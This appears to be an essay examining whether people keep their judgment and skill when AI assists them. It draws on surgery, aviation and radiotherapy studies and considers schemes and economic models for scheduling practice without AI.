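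The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman apply Aristotle's account to AI. They think AI may erode practical wisdom, even if its decisions become fairer than ours, because people will have fewer decisions to practise on. Tsai and Ku find this argument convincing. Many of these decisions are fairly ordinary, such as whom to hire or how much to give to a charity, so the argument supports the need for people to make many decisions themselves more than the need for high stakes. In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang replies that AI could help people develop practical wisdom under the right accountability structure.

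Stuart Dreyfus and his brother Hubert explained in more detail why stakes should matter. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) describes how adults move from following rules to acting on intuition. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number, and an advanced beginner also listens to the engine. Both can stay detached, because they can blame the rule if it works badly. A competent driver notices more than she can attend to, so she has to choose what to focus on without knowing whether she is right. If she then skids on a bend, she feels responsible. A proficient driver senses at once that she is going too fast but still has to work out what to do, while an expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without deliberation.

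Dreyfus thinks emotion takes people beyond competence. Relief and remorse strengthen ways of seeing a situation that worked and weaken those that didn't, until the learner no longer needs rules. For this to happen, she has to take responsibility for her choices and replay them in her mind; enthusiasm or fear of embarrassment isn't enough. This is a problem for augmentation if people treat an AI's recommendation like a rule, because a doctor who follows the recommendation can blame it when things go wrong.

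Dreyfus's main evidence is Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, which found that those who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving and eventually burned out. But some of them may have withdrawn because they were already struggling. Dreyfus also describes an experiment in which a chess master, Julio Kaplan, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud about once a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that experts rely on intuition, but it doesn't show how they acquire it. Dreyfus's theory doesn't require danger to others, since a chess player is upset by a blunder even though it harms nobody else.

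Vallor takes a stricter view. She is concerned with "moral deskilling" in the armed forces, in which soldiers lose the ability to make ethical decisions about force because machines make them instead. A human supervisor may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or may be watching hundreds of drones at once, and neither task teaches the supervisor when force is justified. Vallor argues that overruling a decision takes expertise in making similar decisions, which comes from repeated practice and correction. She doubts that simulations have the "situational richness and moral gravity" to produce real virtue. In a later paper, she wrote that military virtues cannot be acquired "even in a simulator".

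In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) objects that most soldiers see too little combat to form moral habits from it alone, so they must bring moral skill from elsewhere. One of Vallor's examples is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Hovd attributes Thompson's courage partly to his upbringing in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism. One biography can't settle the question, because nobody knows what Thompson would have done without military experience. Hovd's point that most soldiers see little combat is harder to answer, and it also applies outside the military. The gravest decisions are often rare, so few people could learn to make them through live practice alone.

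### What "real stakes" includes

People who say that skill needs real stakes may mean that a wrong decision could hurt someone else, or that the person who made it may have to answer for it. They may also mean that real work provides prompt and accurate feedback, or that real cases are messier than exercises. These features often occur separately, so we can ask which of them people need.

| Activity | Could others be harmed? | Does the person answer for the result? | Is feedback prompt and truthful? | Is the case realistic? |
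|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament chess | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning radiotherapy alone | Yes | Yes | Often slow or unclear | Yes |
| A simulator session | No | Only to an instructor | Usually | Partly |
| Deciding first on a live case, with AI as a check | Yes, but less often | Partly | Prompt, but only as truthful as the AI | Yes |

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in human judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how experts make good decisions under pressure, expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition but ended up mostly agreeing. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues, long practice, and rapid, unequivocal feedback. It does not list danger to others as a condition. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus that such expertise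 emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Serious consequences don't make up for poor feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters but poor performance among court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. A court judge may wrongly take away someone's freedom and never find out. Feedback can also be misleading, even when lives are at stake. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected them, and their illness seemed to confirm his intuition.

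Shanteau's list shows that stakes aren't enough to produce skill, but most of the successful professionals on it had something to lose. Kahneman and Klein suggest that personal risk may also reduce overconfidence. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to it, perhaps partly because they faced direct consequences for their errors. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, tended to refuse questions outside their competence. But they also had clear feedback and standard methods, so their caution may have had little to do with risk.

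Real stakes can even get in the way of learning. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied how people become experts, used the term "deliberate practice" for exercises designed to improve a particular part of someone's performance, with feedback and many repetitions. In a 1993 paper, he and two colleagues contrasted it with paid work, where mistakes can have serious consequences, so people tend to rely on methods they already know. A radiotherapy planner with a patient waiting has good reason not to try an approach she is bad at. She may also wait years to find out whether the tumour returns, and even then she can't be sure her plan was the reason. If she practised on an old case, she could learn its outcome the same afternoon.

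### What people learn on simulators

Simulator training can improve real work, so people can learn without putting others at risk. In a 2002 trial by Seymour and colleagues, 16 surgical residents (doctors training to be surgeons) performed keyhole gallbladder operations on real patients. Half had first practised on a virtual-reality simulator until they matched the scores of experienced surgeons. These residents dissected the gallbladder 29% faster than the others and made about 1.2 errors on average, compared with 7.4.

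The trial was tiny, but a 2011 meta-analysis by Cook and colleagues covered 609 studies of simulation in the health professions. Compared with no training, simulation improved people's technical skill in test settings by about 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. It improved how they worked with real patients by about 0.8 and patients' outcomes by about 0.5. The effect may have been smaller with real patients because simulators leave out something important, but a smaller effect on outcomes would be expected anyway, since they depend on much besides the trainee's skill.

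Comparing simulator training with no training can't show whether simulators can replace live practice. Hays and colleagues' 1992 meta-analysis of pilot training comes a little closer. It found that jet pilots trained better with both simulators and aircraft than with aircraft alone. In a simulator, a pilot can repeat a difficult landing many times in an hour, or practice handling an engine failure that would be reckless to stage in the air. But these pilots also flew real aircraft, so the result supports adding simulators to live practice more than it supports relying on simulators alone.

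Most of this evidence concerns technical skill, but people may also be able to learn parts of judgment without live decisions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care units who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. They then built a course to teach new nurses these signs. The course spread widely, but Kahneman and Klein don't report how much the nurses who took it improved. The fire commanders Klein studied drew on fires they had only imagined or talked about, as well as those they had fought.

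When doctors practise detecting an infection, a course or simulator can show them the right answer. There is often no right answer to how much risk to a patient's bladder is worth accepting for a better chance against a tumour. A simulator can estimate the medical consequences of each plan, but it can't determine which plan a frightened patient would have been right to choose. This makes it hard to give good feedback on judgment in an exercise. Treating a real patient doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor sees only what followed from the plan she chose.

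### Surgeons who watched

For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane studied what happened to trainees when surgeons began operating with robots. The robots made the trainee's help unnecessary, as an AI program can, though they were not AI and moved only as the surgeon directed. Beane spent two years comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five hospitals, and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more.

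In open surgery, a senior surgeon usually needs another pair of hands, so a resident takes part from the start and gradually does more. *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) describes how this stopped working with a four-armed robot that one surgeon controls from a console. Residents either cleared smoke and fluid at the bedside or sat at a second console waiting for a turn. Beane told Masuda (2020), in *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning*, that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice". When residents did operate, surgeons often took back control in front of everyone. One resident compared this to being sent to the corner in a dunce cap, and said that in open surgery, by contrast, "you're still working."

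Only a minority of the residents became competent, although all of them finished training legally entitled to operate with the robot. The others had watched many real operations on patients who could have been harmed. If serious consequences and realistic cases were enough to teach people, these residents should have learned more. They lacked the chance to make their own decisions and see the results. They may also have seen less than they would have in open surgery. According to *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?*, residents in open surgery can watch the surgeon's fingers and learn how pulling on tissue affects the area being operated on, while residents at a distant console can't see the surgeon's movements.

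The residents who succeeded used methods that their hospitals did not officially encourage. Some specialised in robotic surgery early and got less general training as a result. Many practised on simulators and studied recorded operations, and many operated near the limits of their ability with little expert supervision. Their success could be evidence for either simulators or real stakes, and Beane's study can't separate the two influences. Surgeons gave more console time to residents who already operated well, so simulator practice may have helped partly by getting residents more time with patients. The successful residents may also have been more talented or determined to begin with.

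Their success had drawbacks. Beane found that they became highly specialised, although most were heading for jobs that needed general skills, and that they took practice time from their struggling peers. Surgeons who specialise this early may also be unready to switch to open surgery in an emergency, when a patient most needs them as a fallback.

Some hospitals now give residents time to practise on the robot itself. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, describes sessions in which residents learn to move the instruments precisely with hand and foot controls. One resident said the practice showed her where she was struggling and that "it's low stakes." This is close to Ericsson's idea of deliberate practice, but her comment doesn't show how she will perform in an operation.

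### Who bears the risk?

Practising on real cases puts people at risk. Suppose a doctor makes a serious error in three of every hundred treatment plans when she works alone, and in two of every hundred when she uses an AI program. On average, one more patient suffers a serious error for every hundred plans she makes alone. That patient gains nothing from the doctor's practice, although future patients may.

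Hospitals already accept some extra risk to patients treated by trainees because everyone benefits from having experienced doctors later. But in open surgery, residents also gave help that the surgeon needed. A hospital that switches off a working AI program so that a doctor can practise withholds help it could easily have given. It should at least tell patients and let them refuse. Even then, the extra risk could fall mostly on people who don't feel able to say no or can't go elsewhere. The hospital could reduce the harm by having doctors start on simulators and then practise on cases where there is time to correct a mistake.

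Open surgery also gives reason to doubt that such a sacrifice is necessary. Residents were never fully answerable for the patient, because a senior surgeon could step in, yet Beane found that this training worked well. People can therefore learn alongside a more capable partner, although the partner's behaviour matters. When senior surgeons repeatedly took control in robotic surgery, residents had less to do and less to learn from.

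People can also be given too much responsibility. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgment as a limited resource that runs low with fatigue and overload. They imagine a military commander who can handle the current threats but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. If no simpler system or free colleague can help, they think she should consider handing some tasks to an AI to save her judgment for decisions that need it more. They offer no way to measure how much judgment someone has left, but taking away a doctor's AI help for her tenth difficult decision of the day would probably be bad for the patient and possibly for her own learning.

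### Deciding first on a real case

If a resident can learn while a surgeon supervises her, a doctor might also learn while an AI checks her decisions. She would plan a real patient's treatment and commit to the plan before seeing the AI's recommendation. The case would be as realistic as any other, and the patient would be safer than if the doctor worked alone.

Feedback is less certain. The program can respond within minutes, but it can only show her whether her plan matches its own. If the program is wrong, she may change a good plan and never discover that hers was better. Over time she could learn to predict the program's answers instead of what is good for patients, a milder version of the typhoid doctor's mistake. Hospitals would need to later review some of these cases, compare the doctor's first plan with the program's, and ask other experts about the ones where the two differed.

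A doctor's responsibility for her first answer depends on what happens to it. If nobody looks at it, she can enter anything and wait for the program. If it is recorded and she has to explain it to colleagues, she has a reason to get it right even though the program protects the patient. Many hospitals already hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss what went wrong with a patient's care. They could also discuss near misses from first plans. The discussion would have to focus on learning, because a doctor who fears punishment may choose the plan that is easiest to defend.

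Wood and Rebera argue that AI can take over the functional part of a role but never the responsibility. That may be true morally and legally, but Dreyfus's theory is about feeling responsible. A doctor can sign for a treatment and feel that the program made the decision. She can also feel terrible about a bad first plan even if it never reached the patient. If the feeling is what matters, a decide-first design could preserve much of what people get from real stakes.

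Existing experiments don't adequately test whether skill needs real stakes. Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned almost nothing from deciding before they saw the AI's advice, but they were choosing between pictures of meals, answered to nobody and never found out whether the AI was right. A hospital could have doctors decide before seeing the AI's advice, and randomly assign them either to keep their decisions private or to defend a sample of their plans to colleagues. After a year, it could test both groups without AI on unfamiliar cases. If the doctors who had to defend their plans did better, that would suggest that responsibility to colleagues can build skill without putting more patients at risk.

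A program could also behave more like a good supervising surgeon, staying silent while the doctor worked and stepping in only if her plan was likely to cause serious harm. She would then make most decisions herself, including some slightly worse than the program's, so patients would still face a small risk. But she might come to treat silence as approval. She may also have no way to tell when the program has missed something, whereas a resident can usually see when the surgeon has stopped watching.

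## Can judgment be practised in some cases and handed over in others?

Deciding first on every case keeps a doctor in practice but saves her little work. Dividing the cases would save more. She would plan some patients' treatment by herself and only check the program's plan for the rest. If a tenth of the cases were enough to keep her skilled, the hospital would get most of the program's benefit and still have someone who could work without it.

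Splitting cases between a person and an AI only works if somebody can tell which ones the person should keep. It also assumes that the cases she keeps will prepare her for the ones she might have to take back from the AI.

### Who chooses the cases?

Suppose the doctor takes the cases that need judgment and the program takes the rest. Somebody then has to check each case for anything unusual. A case may seem routine until a doctor reads in the notes that the patient lives three hours from the hospital and can't come every day. Noticing such things is a large part of judgment. A doctor who is losing that ability will sort cases badly, and she won't find out, because the hard cases she misses will look easy to her.

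Learners have the same problem. Maier and colleagues point out that people who want to build a skill must judge for themselves whether the AI's help leaves them enough thinking to practise, which is hard for a beginner to tell.

Choosing case by case can also go wrong because, as Tsim and colleagues note, each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while repeated delegation erodes the skill. A doctor might correctly judge for each patient that the program would plan the treatment at least as well as she would, and so finish the year without having planned any herself.

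Many airlines let pilots switch off the automation and fly by hand when conditions allow. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) reports that many pilots called this choice a "catch 22". If they switch the automation off, they have more work and may stray outside the permitted limits, but if they leave it on, their skills fade. The amount of recent hand-flying varied widely between pilots, which Ebbatson thinks may partly reflect their attitude to risk and whether they look for chances to practise. If so, pilots who already feel unsure of themselves could get the least practice under a voluntary scheme.

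The hospital could have the program handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to doctors. Doctors would then miss the cases in which the program is confident but wrong, which are the ones where the hospital most needs a skilled person. They would also see only hard cases.

### What routine cases teach

Experts benefit from practising on routine cases as well as hard ones, because people recognise an unusual case partly by comparing it with ordinary ones. A radiographer who has outlined several hundred healthy bladders knows how much they vary, so she can tell whether an odd shape is within the normal range. Routine work also keeps the basic steps fluent, which leaves more attention for the difficult parts of a hard case.

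*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. If agents take over most routine work, people who step in only for exceptions and failures will lack the awareness that routine work gave them. Junior staff would lose even more, because the narrow, repetitive tasks that build expertise are the ones a company is likely to automate first.

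People also get fewer chances to practise the judgment left to them. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) observe in *Managing the Human Fallback* that people encounter an AI system's limits less often as it takes on more of the work.

Neither paper tests how much routine work people need, and the benefit probably shrinks with repetition. A doctor learns much less from outlining her five-hundredth normal bladder than from outlining her fifth. She also sees plenty of normal anatomy when she checks the program's outlines, as long as they are right. The argument for routine practice is therefore strongest for beginners, who don't yet know what normal looks like. An experienced doctor may need only enough routine cases to maintain that knowledge.

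### A thousand cases a year

A hospital can choose at random which cases staff judge themselves and which they hand over to the AI. Random selection takes no judgment, prevents staff from avoiding the kinds of cases they handle badly, and gives them a mix of routine and hard cases. The drawback is that hard cases are rare, so a random selection will usually include few of them.

Suppose a doctor handles 1,000 cases a year, of which 50 are hard. Before the hospital adopted the program, she handled about one hard case a week without help. The hospital now picks 10% of her cases at random for her to do unaided, which gives her 100 a year, or about two a week. On average, only five of those will be hard, so she would need ten years to get as much unaided experience of hard cases as she used to get in one.

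Her unaided hard cases would come about ten weeks apart on average, but by chance about one gap in fifteen would last more than 6.5 months. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months if researchers measure accuracy, and after about 13 months if they measure speed. These figures are for skills with a physical component, and for people who have largely stopped practising. The doctor still does two unaided cases a week, so she should lose less, unless hard cases require skills that routine ones never exercise.

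The practice also harms some patients. Suppose she makes errors in 12% of cases unaided and in 5% with the program. Her 100 unaided cases a year then produce 12 errors instead of 5. Over the ten years she needs to match one year's former experience of hard cases, that makes 70 extra errors. The program could check her unaided cases afterwards and catch some of these errors, although she would then be working with a backup.

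The hospital could instead give her more of the hard cases to handle unaided. Suppose she makes errors in 40% of hard cases unaided and in 20% with the program. (Her error rates on routine cases would then have to be about 10.5% and 4.2% to fit the overall rates.) If her 100 unaided cases included 25 hard ones, she would get five times as much practice on hard cases, with about 10 extra errors a year instead of 7. That seems worthwhile, but it puts more of the risk on the patients whose treatment is hardest to get right. The hospital would also need to know in advance which cases are hard, which itself takes judgment.

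Past cases avoid both problems, because nobody is at risk and the hospital already knows which of them turned out to be hard. A doctor could work through 45 such cases a year, on top of the five the lottery gives her, and be back to one a week. Whether she would learn as much from them as from live cases depends on how much real stakes matter for building skill.

### A dilemma about transfer

Critics can argue that selective practice puts skill at risk whether or not judgment transfers from one task to another. If judgment is specific to each task, people will lose it in every task they hand over. If it is a general ability, each decision they hand over removes some of the practice that maintains it, so they may get worse even at the tasks they kept.

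Practising some cases and handing over others could work whether judgment is specific to each task or general. If it is specific, a hospital can have staff practise some cases of every task it wants them to stay good at, and accept that they will lose skill at the rest. This takes more time than practising one or two tasks, and it can't prepare anyone for a task that nobody foresaw. If judgment is general, handing over most decisions weakens it only if people need a lot of practice to maintain it. A modest amount might be enough, just as someone can stay fit by running twice a week.

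The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that judgment is partly specific and partly general. A doctor's knowledge of how bladders vary probably doesn't help her outline a spinal cord, but a habit of asking what the patient wants could help with every plan she makes. If she handed over the outlining, she would then lose her knowledge of bladders but mostly keep the habit.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

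Pilots provide the best evidence on this, because automation took over some parts of their job and left others. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

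Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots were flying Boeing 747s for a living and had nearly 18,000 hours of experience on average, but a computer normally did their navigation and they never practised navigating without it. When they had to, only one got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading.

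This result favours the view that skills are specific. These pilots flew hundreds of hours a year and were supposed to follow the computer's navigation as it worked, but this did not preserve the skill they had handed over. The result gives little support to the fear that losing one skill weakens others, since the pilots had become poor navigators but could still fly by hand. However, handling an aircraft is a well-drilled physical skill, so a decline in general judgment would probably show up there last.

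Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly switched off the system that would have warned them. Almost all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

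The seven pilots who had said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, if a hospital rehearses the same program failure every spring, its staff may learn to handle only that failure.

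Ebbatson's research suggests that practice also has to be recent. Pilots in a simulator hand-flew a difficult approach with uneven engine thrust, then abandoned the landing. Their total flying hours had no significant relationship with any measure of how well they flew, but those who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed. The correlation between recent approaches and variation in speed was −0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steadily they held their speed. Pilots who had spent more of their careers in older, less automated aircraft moved the controls somewhat differently, but didn't keep the aircraft any closer to its intended path.

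Better pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, so this correlation doesn't prove that practice made them better. *Flying the Needles* (2016) is less open to that objection because it compared fleets. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, those on long-haul routes, who make only a few flights a month, flew a manual approach less accurately than those on short-haul routes. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience did.

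These two studies found more decline in hand-flying than Casner and colleagues did, probably because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as being more than 10 knots off the assigned speed. Pilots' hand-flying can decline on the finer measures used in the two studies and still be good enough to land the aircraft.

These findings suggest that practising on tumours won't keep a doctor good at everything else, but that a hospital may be able to keep the skills it wants by scheduling regular practice in each one. Research on pilots still can't show whether weighing a patient's wishes against a medical risk works the same way as navigation, which has a right answer.

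### Saving judgment for where it matters

Wood and Rebera are more positive about handing over work. They treat judgment as a limited resource, so a doctor who hands over forty small decisions could save her judgment for the one that matters most.

Wood and Rebera don't think this justifies handing over whatever a machine can do. They are writing about opaque systems, whose workings the user can't inspect, and their default is not to use them. People should hand over a task only if they expect to run out of judgment before making all the important decisions. Wood and Rebera imagine a "judgment meter" that runs from 100 down to 0. Anyone who has handed over work should end the day close to 0. Someone with plenty left has handed over too much and should think about how to assess themselves better next time.

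Under this rule, the doctor would do everything herself on a quiet day and use the program on a frantic one. Nobody has to know which cases are good practice, but the doctor does have to know her own limits and admit them, and Wood and Rebera accept that some people can't. In the armed forces, their main example, a superior would decide for such people, as superiors already do when they give a struggling soldier more explicit orders. The problem of selection then passes to the superior, who has to judge both the work and the person doing it.

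The rule could also leave a doctor with no capacity for judgment at the end of the day, and so unfit to handle an emergency at six o'clock. Wood and Rebera say that novices use up more of this capacity than veterans on the same decision. A novice would therefore run out sooner and have grounds to hand over more decisions, although she needs the practice most. They advise inexperienced people to put off using such systems, if possible, until they have learned enough, but a busy department may not be able to wait. Where staff are always short of time, they are always about to run out of capacity, and an exception meant for emergencies becomes the normal way of working.

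Wood and Rebera also describe a "more insidious" kind of deskilling. People may always hand over the same type of task first, because doing so frees the most judgment. They would then lose that skill even if they followed the rule perfectly. Wood and Rebera say there is no "surefire method" of preventing this, since the choice makes sense each time. They suggest that people reflect on which of their abilities may be fading, and they hope that gains in skills such as judgment itself will make up for the loss of technical skill.

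In radiotherapy, outlining organs was the first task doctors handed over. If outlining helped build their judgment, a doctor who hands it over conserves judgment today but gives up some of the practice that produced it. Wood and Rebera's argument is about how much judgment a person has left today, while deskilling is about how good that judgment will be in five years. Both problems can be real, and a rule that conserves judgment today will not necessarily prevent deskilling.

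People may also fail to use the attention they save for anything important. Cockpit automation was meant to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight. Casner and colleagues asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds were on something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. These pilots were not overloaded, so under Wood and Rebera's rule they should not have handed over the navigation. The result therefore supports Wood and Rebera's default more than it counts against their view of judgment.

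### Ways of scheduling unaided work

Few people track their own judgment that carefully, so most proposals rely on a schedule or a system instead. The proposals differ mainly in who or what chooses the cases people judge without AI.

| Scheme | What chooses the unaided cases | Hard cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random unaided cases | Chance | A few | Long gaps between hard cases |
| AI-free days | The calendar | A few | Staff can put off difficult work until the next day |
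| Minimum caseload before access | The stage of training | Whatever arrives during training | Does nothing to maintain skill afterwards |
| Handing over only when overloaded | The worker or a superior | Few on busy days | Understaffed departments may never practise |
| Task routing that builds skill | Software | As many as it can identify | Someone has to teach the software which cases are worth practising |

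AI-free days are the simplest option to run. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study effectively had such days, but their detection rate without AI still fell. If AI caused that fall, doing about half the work without it was not enough to prevent the decline, at least at first. The Japanese doctors also kept working without AI, but showed no such decline. How people behave when working without AI may matter more than how much of that work they do.

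Another option is to alternate longer blocks of assisted and unassisted work. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant decline among experienced Norwegian doctors after a block of about 180 AI-assisted colonoscopies each, which is mildly encouraging for a hospital that wants to switch its program off for a few months at a time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) also recommends alternating, but with unassisted tasks that get harder over time and come with feedback, so switching the program off would not be enough by itself.

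A minimum caseload is meant to prevent never-skilling by requiring trainees to handle a set number of cases without AI before they can use it. Singh and colleagues list it among the measures institutions use, along with AI-free settings and staged access. Trainees see routine and hard cases in their natural mix, so they can learn what normal looks like. But a trainee can get through 200 cases without learning much from them.

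Testing people without AI is a more direct check. Yao suggests this because the AI-free qualifying rounds of the programming contests seem to screen out people who had let AI do their practice for them. People could then train however they liked, provided they passed. Yao worries that weaker users may be the ones who rely on AI this way, which would widen the gap between them and stronger users. A contest can turn away people who fail, but a hospital would have to decide what to do with a doctor it had spent years training. It would also have to repeat the test, because a single test shows only what the doctor can do that day.

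In the most ambitious scheme, proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, a system that distributes work between people and AI agents would occasionally give people tasks that it would normally give to an agent, at a small loss of efficiency. For junior staff, they propose "curriculum-aware" routing, in which the system would track what each person can do and assign tasks slightly beyond it. An AI agent would at first help with templates or do part of the work, then withdraw as the person improved.

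In principle, software could assign cases according to the practice each person needs, an idea that Tomašev and colleagues describe but do not test. A trainee would get routine cases while she still needed them, then a growing share of hard ones. An experienced doctor would get the kinds of case she had not handled for months. This would be much more efficient than assigning cases by lottery, but the software would have to predict which cases each person would find hard before anyone had worked on them. An employer would also need detailed records of what each person can't do, and staff may not want it to have them.

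*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single task, such as performance driving, in which a person and a machine share control. The machine guides the learner towards situations she can learn from while keeping her performance high, and the paper reports that this can help prevent skill from fading. The method suits driving because the learner meets similar bends repeatedly and finds out at once if she took one badly. A hospital can't choose which patient arrives next to suit the learner, but it could choose her next case from its archive.

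These schemes can be combined. A hospital could require a minimum caseload during training, then give qualified doctors a random sample of live cases and add hard ones from the archive. The random sample would show how well a doctor does on ordinary work when she can't choose her cases, and the archive would give her practice on hard cases, which seldom turn up.

### How much unaided work is enough?

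No experiment has compared different amounts of unaided work over several years. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model instead. It describes a person's skill H, from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks she hands over, D. Skill changes over time according to this equation:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part of the equation describes learning, which is proportional to 1 − D, the share of tasks the person still does, and slows as she nears full skill. Learning also depends on her current skill, H, because people learn more easily when they already know something. The small constant ε lets someone with no skill learn a little. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up as she hands over more tasks. The constants α and β set the rates of learning and forgetting. In a second equation, people hand over more when the AI is better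 than they are and when others around them do the same.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people using an AI with 90% of an expert's ability, which failed 5% of the time. With no compulsory practice, people's skill settled at about 0.16 of full skill. It settled at 0.22 when they had to do 10% of their tasks without AI, 0.31 at 20%, 0.42 at 30% and 0.53 at 40%. Park and colleagues highlight that 20% practice preserves 92% more skill than none, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. Even two days a week without AI leaves them with about half.

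These numbers are not forecasts. Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting from studies, including the Turkish and Polish ones, that each provided a single measure of decline. For aviation, 38% of pilots failed certain tasks, and they treated this as a 38% loss of skill, which is a very rough conversion. They acknowledge that the evidence does not yet support the model's most dramatic prediction, a sudden collapse once AI passes a certain level of ability. The model also implies that people who have lost nearly all their skill can hardly recover it. But the accountants who lost their software got much of their skill back within about two years, though they had old reports to learn from and may have had more skill left than the model assumes.

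The model's biggest limitation for dividing up cases is that it treats all tasks as equally good practice. In the model, a doctor who spends her unaided day on easy cases keeps as much skill as one who sees a mixture. In a real hospital, the right percentage of unaided work would depend on which cases she gets, so 10% chosen well could preserve more of her skill than 30% chosen badly.

Park and colleagues also tried a version of their model with two skills, to test the argument that people can use the time AI saves them to get better at something else. When people handed over one skill and put all the time they saved into the other, their average skill ended up slightly higher than before, which is the kind of gain Wood and Rebera hope for. The gain lasted only while the AI was poor at the second skill. Once it was good at both, people lost both. In the model, the two skills are independent,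 so it can't show what happens if the second depends on practising the first.

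## What does practice cost, and who pays for it?

Every way of keeping people in practice gives up something the AI would have provided. A hospital whose doctors plan a tenth of their cases without AI loses about a tenth of the time the AI would have saved, and a few more patients suffer errors. Managers see these losses within months. Any benefit comes years later, when the AI is down and a doctor can still plan a treatment herself, and by then she may work somewhere else.

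Several economists modelled this conflict in 2026. A model can show what sensible people and firms would do if skill fades, and who would end up worse off, but finding out how fast skill fades takes evidence from people at work.

### A loss worth choosing

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, describe a single worker and a decision-maker who sets how much she uses AI. Her skill, S, is what she produces in a year without AI, and S̄ is the most skill she could reach. The share of her work that she hands to AI is u, which runs from 0 to 1. Her output is:

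output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first part is the work she still does herself, and the rest is what she gets from the AI. α is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, while β measures how much its contribution depends on the user's skill. A tool that fills in standard reports has a high α and a low β, while a tool for advising clients on strategy has the reverse, because it is little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. The constant γ makes each further bit of AI use less valuable than the last, since people hand over the easiest tasks first.

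Her skill changes over time according to a second equation:

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

Here κ sets how fast she learns and forgets. If u stays the same, her skill moves towards S̄(1 − u), so someone who hands over half her work eventually has half the skill she could have had.

The last symbol, δ, measures the decision-maker's impatience. If δ is 0.1, output a year from now counts for about a tenth less than output today, and producing one unit a year forever is worth 1/0.1, or 10 units today.

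Suppose the worker starts at full skill, with S̄, α, β and γ all equal to 1 and κ equal to 0.3. Output is then S + u − u². Handing over slightly more work raises current output at a rate of 1 − 2u, but it also reduces her future skill. The discounted loss from that reduction is κS̄/(δ + κ), which is 0.75 when δ is 0.1. A patient decision-maker therefore increases u until 1 − 2u equals 0.75, at u = 0.125.

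Her output jumps from 1 to 1.11. As her skill fades, her output declines. After about seven years it falls below 1, the level she would have kept without AI, and it eventually settles at 0.98. But the total discounted value of her output is 10.16, compared with 10 without AI, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. Caosun and Aral call this "steady-state loss". Someone who makes this choice for herself has made no mistake, and warning her that skill fades wouldn't change her mind, because she has already taken it into account.

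### When a manager decides

Suppose a manager who expects to stay in the job for about three years sets u. Caosun and Aral represent this with a δ of 0.33. The future loss of skill then counts for 0.48 instead of 0.75, so the manager raises u to 0.26.

| | Without AI | Patient decision-maker | Impatient manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work handed to AI (u) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Output at the start | 1 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
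| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Worker's total, discounted at 0.1 | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

The worker's output stays above its pre-AI level for about four and a half years. It is still about 4% above that level when the manager moves on after three years, so nothing looks wrong. The policy is a clear success under the manager's discounting, with a total of 3.24 against 3.03 without AI. But the worker has a longer career ahead of her, and her total is 9.97 with AI, compared with 10 without it.

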